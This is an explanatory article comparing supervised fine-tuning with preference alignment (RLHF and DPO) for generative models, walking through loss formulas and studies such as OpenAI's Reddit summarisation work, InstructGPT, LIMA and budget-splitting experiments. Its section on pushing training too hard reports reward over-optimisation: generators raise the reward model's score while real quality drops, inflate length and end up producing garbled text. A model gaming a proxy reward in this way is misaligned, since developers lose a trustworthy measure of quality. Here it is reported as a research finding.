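# Preference alignment compared with supervised fine-tuning on reference data in generative models

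## The two kinds of training data and how each trains a model

A generative model produces text, images or sound in response to an input. Developers usually build one in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of general data, and fine-tuning then adjusts it for a particular job using a much smaller dataset. Two kinds of human-made data are common in fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people supply a good output for each input, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. In preference alignment, people choose the better of two outputs for the same input, and training moves the model toward the kind of output they choose. Researchers have compared the two methods in summarisation, chat assistants, translation, captioning, and image and sound generation.

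A reference is the target output that a dataset pairs with an input, and papers often call it the ground truth. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic audio captioning, includes a reference that a person wrote for one sound recording, "Swarm of bees buzzing and two men speaking". For the same clip, one trained model wrote "A man is talking while there is a continuous buzzing of an insect", and another wrote "A man speaks and a woman laughs". If a listener hears the clip and chooses the better of the two models' captions, those captions and the listener's choice make up a preference pair. A listener would presumably choose the first caption. It leaves out one of the men and mentions only one insect, but the second leaves out the bees and adds a woman.

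A reference caption is a whole sentence, while a preference label is a single bit. But the label bears directly on mistakes that models make, whereas the reference gives no information about how bad any other caption is. The preferred caption isn't necessarily good, since both captions in a pair can be poor. One reason to collect preferences is that people often find choosing a caption easier than writing one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to gather than expert demonstrations.

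### Supervised fine-tuning

A text model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write $x$ for the input, $y^*$ for the reference, which has $n$ tokens $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_n$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$ from input $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a number called the loss. For SFT the loss on one example is the negative log-probability of the reference:

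$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^*|x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the sum runs over only the output tokens.

Suppose the model has reached "Swarm of", treating each word as one token, and the next token in the reference is "bees". If the model gives "bees" a probability of 0.5, this position adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.0. Each training step pushes "bees" up and pushes every other token down in proportion to its current probability. The loss at this position depends only on the probability of "bees", so it would be 0.69 whether the model put the remaining half of its probability on "insects" or on "pianos". *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI study by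 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, also criticizes the loss for not distinguishing important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms.

Different annotators word things differently, so a model that minimises the average loss over a large dataset spreads its probability over their wordings in proportion to how often each occurs. It also learns to reproduce their mistakes in proportion to their frequency. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to know about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

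The reference also supplies the context at every step. During SFT, the model predicts token $t$ from the reference's earlier tokens, even where it would have generated something else. In use, it must rely on its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can lead to a context that training never covered.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference label has no target sentence whose probability training could raise. The usual first step is to turn the labels into scores, with a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output $y$ for an input $x$ has some score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ (written $y_1 \succ y_2$) depends on the two scores like this:

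$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a given input doesn't change any prediction. This means the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting their scores so that the human-written references averaged zero.

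Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to estimate them. Call it $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. Let $y_w$ be the output that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The loss on one pair is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

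A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the network scores the preferred output three points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points below. For text, the network is typically a copy of the SFT language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for the complete answer.

The reward model learns from pairs but then scores outputs one at a time, including outputs that no person has judged. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N, which samples N outputs for an input, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires N generations for every answer but no further training of the generator. Xiao and Zhu class this sort of rescoring as alignment at inference time, meaning while the model is in use.

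### RLHF and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the reward model's judgments into the generator itself. In reinforcement learning a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The objective for a generator $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

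The first term is the average reward over inputs $x$ from a dataset $D$ and outputs $y$ that the generator samples for them. The second term involves $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, from which preference training begins. (Papers often call it the "reference model", though it has no connection with the references in a dataset.) KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

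$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

In each round of training, the generator writes an output for an input, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ from the score. If the output is now ten times as likely as it was at the start of training, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the deduction is 0.23 points. An update then raises the probability of outputs that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Stiennon and colleagues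 used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for these updates, a widely used algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the model.

This loop uses no reference outputs, and the human labels enter only through $r_\phi$. The KL penalty therefore matters, because the reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited set of outputs, and its scores may be meaningless for outputs far from that set. If the penalty is too weak, training can raise the score so far that real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the generator's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, and that it discourages the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

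### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model and constant sampling from the generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both. It begins from a known solution to the RLHF objective. For any fixed reward $r$, the best possible generator is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

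The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to write the laughing-woman caption as the insect caption, and the insect caption's reward is one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the insect caption's probability relative to the other caption rises by a factor of 7.4, making it 3.7 times as likely. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is only 1.6, so the laughing-woman caption, which is wrong, remains slightly more likely. A caption to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

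The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. But it can run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the generator:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. The $Z(x)$ terms are identical, so they cancel. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the generator in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

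$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ measures how much more likely output $y$ has become since training began, and the loss falls as this value rises for the preferred output relative to the other. The KL constraint is implicit in the comparison with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), so the loss has no explicit penalty term.

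Each step pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary, because a simpler version without it could make the language model degenerate in their experiments. The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one drops faster. The SFT loss on an example depends only on the target's probability, so it falls only when the target becomes more likely.

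### How word-overlap metrics score an output

References are useful for evaluation as well as training. A program can compare a model's output with one or more references and return a score without further human work. The three best-known scores of this kind count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words.

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference where it appears most often, so an output like "the the the" does not score well. The common version takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE comes from summarisation and measures mainly recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. One variant, ROUGE-L, instead uses the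 longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

When single words are matched against the reference, "Swarm of bees buzzing and two men speaking", the accurate caption and the wrong one score almost the same. The accurate insect caption has 13 words, of which two ("buzzing" and "of") are in the reference, for a score of 15%. The wrong caption, with the laughing woman, has seven words and shares only "and", for a score of 14%. Two of these three matches are "of" and "and", which don't describe the sound. "Insect" doesn't count as a match for "bees", "talking" for "speaking", or "man" for "men". Neither caption shares two consecutive words with the reference, so the plain four-word version of BLEU gives both zero.

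Recall does somewhat better here. The insect caption contains two of the reference's eight words (25%), though one of them is "of", and the inaccurate caption contains one (12.5%). ROUGE-L ranks the inaccurate caption higher because it is shorter. Each caption's longest common subsequence with the reference is one word, since "of" comes before "buzzing" in the reference but after it in the insect caption.

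CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), a metric designed for image captions, weights each n-gram by its rarity, so an n-gram that appears in the references for many images counts for little. It lists the weighted counts for the candidate caption and for each reference, measures how closely the candidate's list points in the same direction as each reference's (their cosine similarity), and averages the results over the references and over n-grams of one to four words. The original version first reduces words to their stems, which would give the wrong caption an extra match between "speaks" and "speaking". Still, in a collection where speech is more common than buzzing, CIDEr would probably rank the insect caption first because of the word "buzzing". A later variant, CIDEr-D, drops the stemming and adds penalties for length mismatch and repetition, because a system tuned to the original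 metric could raise its score with long, repetitive captions.

One example with one reference is a hard test for any of these metrics. Vedantam and colleagues ran a broader test with 48 references per image. They asked people which of two captions was more similar to the references and counted how often each metric agreed. When one caption belonged to a different image, BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr all agreed with people at least 97% of the time. When both were machine-written captions of the same image, BLEU and ROUGE agreed 64% of the time and CIDEr 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing training methods requires ranking two machine outputs for the same input, and most datasets have far fewer than 48 references per input. In a pilot, ROUGE's agreement with people rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five.

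The researchers deliberately asked people in that test about similarity. They had noticed that the caption most like a typical human caption is often not the one people judge best. Even a flawless overlap metric would therefore measure something different from a preference label.

### What changes when studies compare the two

It is tempting to read a contest between SFT and RLHF as a contest between references and preferences. But the label is only one of three things that normally change together. The loss changes too, and so does the source of the outputs from which the model learns. Other combinations are possible, and some of them are in regular use:

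| Method | Label | Loss or objective | Whose outputs the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference | Negative log-probability of the target | Those of the people who wrote the references |
| SFT on the preferred output of each pair | Preference | Negative log-probability of the target | Those of whoever or whatever wrote the pairs |
| DPO | Preference | Logistic loss on the pair | Those of whoever or whatever wrote the pairs |
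| RLHF | Preference, through a reward model | Expected reward with a KL penalty | Its own, fresh during training |
| Reinforcement learning with CIDEr as the reward | Reference | Expected reward | Its own, fresh during training |

SFT and RLHF differ in every column of the table, so if RLHF does better, the cause could be the preference labels, a loss that can make bad outputs less likely, or training on the model's own outputs. Comparing RLHF with reinforcement learning on CIDEr comes much closer to isolating the effect of the preference labels. Comparing DPO with SFT on the preferred outputs changes the loss while keeping the same pairs, although SFT doesn't use the rejected outputs.

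On-policy learning trains a model on outputs it has just produced itself. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies preference methods by whether they are on-policy and, more broadly, by whether they are online, gathering new outputs during training, or offline, using a fixed dataset. Preference alignment includes both online methods, such as RLHF with PPO, and offline ones, such as standard DPO. Preference data and reference data can also overlap. Stiennon and colleagues included human-written references among the candidates in the pairs they showed to annotators, so some of their preference data contained judgments of the references themselves.

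RLHF normally starts from an SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues describe SFT as the first of three phases, followed by reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and Winata and colleagues report that it typically comes first across text, speech and vision. One practical reason is that a model that cannot yet write a passable summary will not produce pairs worth comparing. DPO also normally starts from an SFT model. When the SFT model that generated a set of preference pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first make a substitute by running SFT on the preferred outputs.

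Most studies therefore compare SFT alone with SFT followed by preference training. The second model is trained on the same references as the first, plus extra labels and computation. If it performs better, that is good evidence that preference training adds something to SFT. Testing whether the same effort spent on more or better references would have added as much requires a control group that many studies do not include.

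## Summarising Reddit posts from human comparisons

The 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues set the pattern for many later comparisons of the two methods. It tested models on summarising posts from Reddit, a site of topical forums. People who write long posts often add a one- or two-sentence summary labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". A public dataset of about three million such posts already existed, and each post's TL;DR served as a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. To limit the effect of length on which summary looked better, they also kept only posts whose TL;DR had between 24 and 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts.

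### An earlier attempt that learned to copy

Much of the same OpenAI team had tried this the year before, with odd results, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each text, paid workers picked the best of four summaries, and the largest runs used 60,000 of these choices. In the main version, reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model, without SFT, so the reference summaries played no part in training.

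The workers preferred this model's summaries to the references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. It showed some skill in choosing what to copy, since its summary began with the post's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". Even so, the workers slightly preferred a program that always returned the source's first three sentences.

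On Reddit, the systems compared like this. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the post supported everything in it.

| System | Average ROUGE score | Posts won against the preference-only model | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the post | 11.8 | 55% | Not measured |
| SFT | 11.9 | 3% | 8 |
| Preference training only | 11.2 | – | 26 |
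| SFT, then preference training | 12.5 | 20% | 11 |

The preference-only model has the lowest ROUGE score, but the workers rated it far above both models that had learned from references. The accuracy column explains part of this difference. Workers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a sentence copied whole from a post is usually accurate. The SFT model paraphrased, and it often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences.

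The workers also preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's own summary 97% of the time, which accuracy does not explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many workers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. Their agreement figures are consistent with this. When choosing the best of four summaries, two workers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a worker and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The workers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. The reward model learned that standard, and the generator then produced summaries that met it. The researchers also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that had trained it, since high scores might show only that the model had fitted the workers' habits.

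### Better labels and larger models

OpenAI changed how it collected labels for its 2020 study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary judged. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held individual video calls with them. They asked the contractors to judge how well a summary conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. On a sample of pairs of summaries, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves and 50% expected from guessing.

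The finished dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, and many are close calls. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two pairs of summaries, each judged by 22 people. For a question about a road trip, the judges split 11 to 11. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the summary which explained that the man was separated from his wife and that the writer's friends disapproved. The other summary left out the separation and garbled the part about the friends.

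Gooding and Mansoor also trained reward models on different selections of 2,000 comparisons. The model trained on the most disputed pairs was the least accurate on new comparisons. The most accurate model was trained on a mixture of easy and disputed pairs, and it beat a model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement. A reward model apparently learns less about the finer differences between summaries when it is trained only on obvious choices.

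Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-style language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They followed the usual sequence of SFT on the Reddit references, reward modelling on the comparisons, and PPO for a million summaries. They kept the reward model fixed during each run, whereas the 2019 system kept retraining its reward model on new labels.

The contractors then compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries for posts held out from training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries 61% of the time, but those of an SFT model about ten times as large 43% of the time. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries about 70% of the time.

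A model that imitated the references perfectly would win about half of these comparisons. The large SFT model won 43%, which was already close to that level, so a larger SFT model would have had little to gain from better imitation. On a separate seven-point scale for overall quality, the contractors gave the top mark to 45% of summaries from the larger preference-trained model, compared with 20% of those from an SFT model of the same size and 23% of the references. The largest gains were in coverage, or how much of the post's important content a summary included. The preference-trained models still made factual errors.

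### How much of the gain was length

The contractors tended to favour longer summaries, and the preference-trained models came to write up to the length limit. To measure this effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the contractors' judgments from which model wrote the summary and how long it was relative to the reference. Adjusting for length lowered the larger preference-trained model's win rate against the reference from about 70% to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained models and SFT.

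Adjusting for length may remove some real quality along with the padding, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But the reward model did overvalue length. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The labels favour longer summaries only slightly. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, measured the released comparisons and found a median of 32 tokens for the preferred summaries and 30 for the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified this slight preference into a strong one, because when each extra detail earns a little more reward, training pushes the model to keep adding details until it reaches the length limit.

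### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues also had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles without further training. The articles came from the CNN and Daily Mail dataset and were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. The Reddit-trained models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news. Pairwise comparisons would therefore have been hard to interpret, so the contractors rated each summary on the seven-point scale.

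When summarising news articles, the larger preference-trained model scored almost as well as a model of the same size given SFT on the news references, and clearly better than the model given SFT on Reddit alone. OpenAI reports that, at equal length, it scored above the news references themselves. The reward model also carried over to news, where its choices matched the contractors' in 66.5% of comparisons, while the contractors agreed with one another in 66.9%.

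SFT on Reddit teaches a model how Reddit users summarise their own posts, and much of that doesn't help it summarise news. The contractors' choices apparently carried information about good summaries in general. The test is limited, though, because all the models had already seen news articles in pretraining, and only the fine-tuning data lacked them. The news references may also be easy to beat, since workers in the 2019 study preferred an article's first three sentences to them 89% of the time (though those workers tended to favour copied text). The test also covers only one change of domain, which is one reason later researchers reran the comparison on the same data with tighter controls.

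### ROUGE against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also used the comparisons to test how well ROUGE predicts human preferences. For pairs of summaries from the SFT models, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the preference-trained models, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still picked the preferred summary about 62% of the time. The probability that an SFT model assigned to each summary matched human preferences no more than 50% of the time.

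A likely reason is that resemblance to a reference indicates quality only while the outputs are worse than the reference. A passable summary will usually share more words with the post author's own summary than a garbled one will. Once two summaries are both better than the author's, the one that overlaps more with it may simply have left out the same things.

The researchers next used each score for best-of-N selection and had people compare the chosen summaries with the references. A larger N optimises harder for the score. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller N than selection by the reward model, and its best result was substantially worse. ROUGE even had the advantage of using the reference for the post being summarised, which a working system would not have.

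This is better evidence for preference labels than the comparison between SFT (43%) and RLHF (61%), because both sets of summaries were selected by the same procedure and only the score differed. Between SFT and RLHF, the loss and the source of the training outputs also changed. The result still depends on the reference summaries, and each post had only one, written by a Reddit user.

Gooding and Mansoor had their reward models, trained only on Reddit comparisons, score machine-written news summaries that outside experts had already rated on four qualities. They measured how closely each score's ranking matched the experts', using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The reward model in this table was trained on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons.

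| Quality rated by experts | Reward model | Best of three ROUGE variants |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Factual consistency with the article | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.41 |

These experts did not label the Reddit data, so the reward model's advantage cannot come from having learned their personal habits. But the advantage depends on good labels. The reward model trained on the most disputed comparisons did worse than ROUGE on all four qualities, and its correlation with coherence was slightly negative.

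### What happens when training pushes too hard

Even a reward model that beats ROUGE only estimates what people want. To see how far they could trust it, Stiennon and colleagues trained generators with different values of $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, so that some stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. People then compared each generator's summaries with the references, and the researchers plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model.

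The resulting curve rises and then falls. At small divergences, summaries with more predicted reward were better. At larger divergences, people's preference for the summaries levelled off and began to drop, while predicted reward kept rising. At the far end of the curve, predicted reward was negatively correlated with people's preferences. This was an early measurement of over-optimisation in a language model. The summaries at that end are hardly readable. A heavily optimised summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then breaks down further and ends in obscenities.

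OpenAI reported that summary quality peaked when the predicted reward roughly matched the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Quality may have fallen beyond that point because the reward model was scoring texts unlike those it had learned from, and giving them higher scores than almost all the human-written summaries in the dataset.

Developers can't tell when quality peaks by watching the reward, because the reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. They need new human judgments of the generator's outputs. Selecting by ROUGE has the same problem, and in the best-of-N test quality peaked sooner. SFT fails differently because its targets are all texts that someone wrote. Training on them too long tends to make a model repeat its training data.

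### The missing comparison

The preference-trained models benefited from thousands of hours that skilled contractors spent comparing summaries, while the SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have had the contractors spend similar time writing good summaries, with SFT on the results as the baseline. They explain in an appendix that this would have been prohibitively expensive.

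Those users wrote their TL;DRs to appear alongside the full post, so they could leave things out or refer back to the text. The contractors judged how well a summary served a reader who would never see the post. OpenAI concedes that the references are "not the highest possible quality", and that the models had therefore probably not reached human level even though they beat the references. In a later paper from largely the same team, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) write that Reddit TL;DRs are often not good summaries of the original text. The 61% result therefore shows that the choices of trained contractors can lift a model above these particular references, but not whether the same contractors could have lifted it as far by writing their own references.

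Another concern is that the final evaluation used the same workforce that had supplied the training comparisons, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had warned about. A model tuned to one group's choices ought to please that group more than a model tuned to Reddit users' writing does. This is less worrying than it was in 2019 because the contractors and researchers agreed closely, so they at least shared a standard.

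Later replications used language models as judges. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole pipeline with open models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-3.5 compare the summaries with the references. As in the original study, larger preference-trained models won more often. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes an improved form of RLHF and uses ordinary PPO as a baseline. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the SFT model's 70.4% of the time for one 2.8-billion-parameter model and 68.4% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter one.

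Preference training's advantage over SFT therefore does not depend on the judgements of one group of contractors, although a language model judge may be biased towards longer or more polished text. However, these replications keep the original references, so their SFT training data is no better than that of Stiennon and colleagues.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives some idea of how much SFT could gain from better targets. People wrote comments on 100 machine-written summaries, and GPT-3 revised the summaries using those comments. Two models were then trained with the same loss, one on the revised summaries and one on the unrevised ones. The first won 51% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and the second won 44%. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the first model 57% of the time. Each figure has a margin of about five points, so the size of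 the gain is uncertain. Wu and colleagues ran the more direct test on passages from books, with the same labellers writing the summaries and making the comparisons.

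## What a fixed annotation budget buys

The Reddit study had no control group in which the contractors wrote summaries instead of comparing them. Any developer with a limited annotation budget must choose whether annotators write demonstrations, which are references meant to show the model what to do, or read several model outputs and say which is best. Two well-known results from 2022 and 2023 seem to conflict on how useful these comparisons are.

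### InstructGPT and LIMA

OpenAI later applied the method it had used for summaries to general requests, such as writing a story or answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team used these demonstrations for SFT on GPT-3. The contractors also ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking produces preference pairs quickly, because one ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on the pairs and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

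The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of two points. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, ranked the models similarly.

This comparison is fairer than the Reddit one in one respect, because the demonstrations came from hired contractors rather than forum users. But the rankings were again collected in addition to the demonstrations, so the 73.4% does not measure what spending the same hours on more demonstrations would have added. The SFT model also benefited a little from the rankings, since the team used the reward model to choose which version of it to keep. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that comparisons were necessarily the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested that labellers could instead edit a model's answers or write criticisms of them.

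The study also suggests that the kind of demonstration matters more than the number. The team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a public collection, either FLAN or T0. Both collections contain many tasks with short, easily scored answers. Each of these models won less than 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations of how to answer the kinds of requests customers made.

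In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea much further by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference data. They selected 750 demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves, in a uniform style, and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

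Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so 50% does not mean two systems were level. The rival systems also started from different pretrained models. LIMA shows that a strong pretrained model can become a good assistant with very few demonstrations, but Zhou and colleagues did not test how much preference training would have improved it.

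Zhou and colleagues did test whether more demonstrations would help, using a 7-billion-parameter model and having GPT-3.5 grade its answers on a six-point scale. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point. In a separate test with the 65-billion-parameter model, adding 30 multi-turn conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. Adding demonstrations therefore seems to stop helping early, unless the new ones are better or more varied. They acknowledge that such examples take considerable mental effort to write and that this work is hard to scale up.

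The two results are compatible. A few good demonstrations may teach a model most of what demonstrations can teach it, and preference labels may then add something else. Testing this requires a fixed total budget, which neither study used.

### Five ways to split one budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared ways of splitting a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO, using more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and the rest were preference pairs for DPO. For example, with a budget of 10,000 and a 25% SFT share, a model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both openly available pretrained models.

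| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit users' own TL;DRs | Comparisons by OpenAI's contractors | Win rate against the reference, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated response to each prompt in a public dataset | The highest- and lowest-rated responses to other prompts in the same dataset | Win rate against existing responses, judged by GPT-4o |
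| Instruction following | Examples from Tülu 3, an open training collection | Pairs from Tülu 3 | Share of instructions followed |
| Grade-school maths | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was correct | Solutions by a small Llama model, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, combining SFT with preference pairs did better, and the best splits put an increasing share of the budget into the pairs. Combining them helped least in mathematics, where even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

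On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) worked about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). The extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs brought no clear benefit, which fits the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found. Too much SFT may even hinder later training. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that switching from SFT to reinforcement learning too early limited the final scores, but that continuing SFT for too long left the model less able to improve afterwards.

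Some of the four tasks compare the two methods more fairly than others. In summarisation, both kinds of data come from the Reddit study, so preference data might win only because the contractors judged summaries better than the forum users wrote them. The helpfulness comparison is more even because the researchers split one pool of prompts at random. But they also used the ratings to pick the demonstrations, so SFT learned from human judgments of quality too. In mathematics, GPT-4o supplied both the demonstrations and the preference scores, so the result may not carry over to human labels.

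Smaller studies show that extra preference data is not always worth buying. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and DPO on two preference datasets in over 300 experiments and found cases in which SFT did better. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) found no correlation between a model's performance and the amount or quality of its preference data. They started from Zephyr-7b, an already fine-tuned chat model, so it may have had less left to learn from the labels.

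### The cold-start problem

The trend towards preference data stops short of a budget with no demonstrations. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on pretrained models, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The largest eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following but made only modest progress in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

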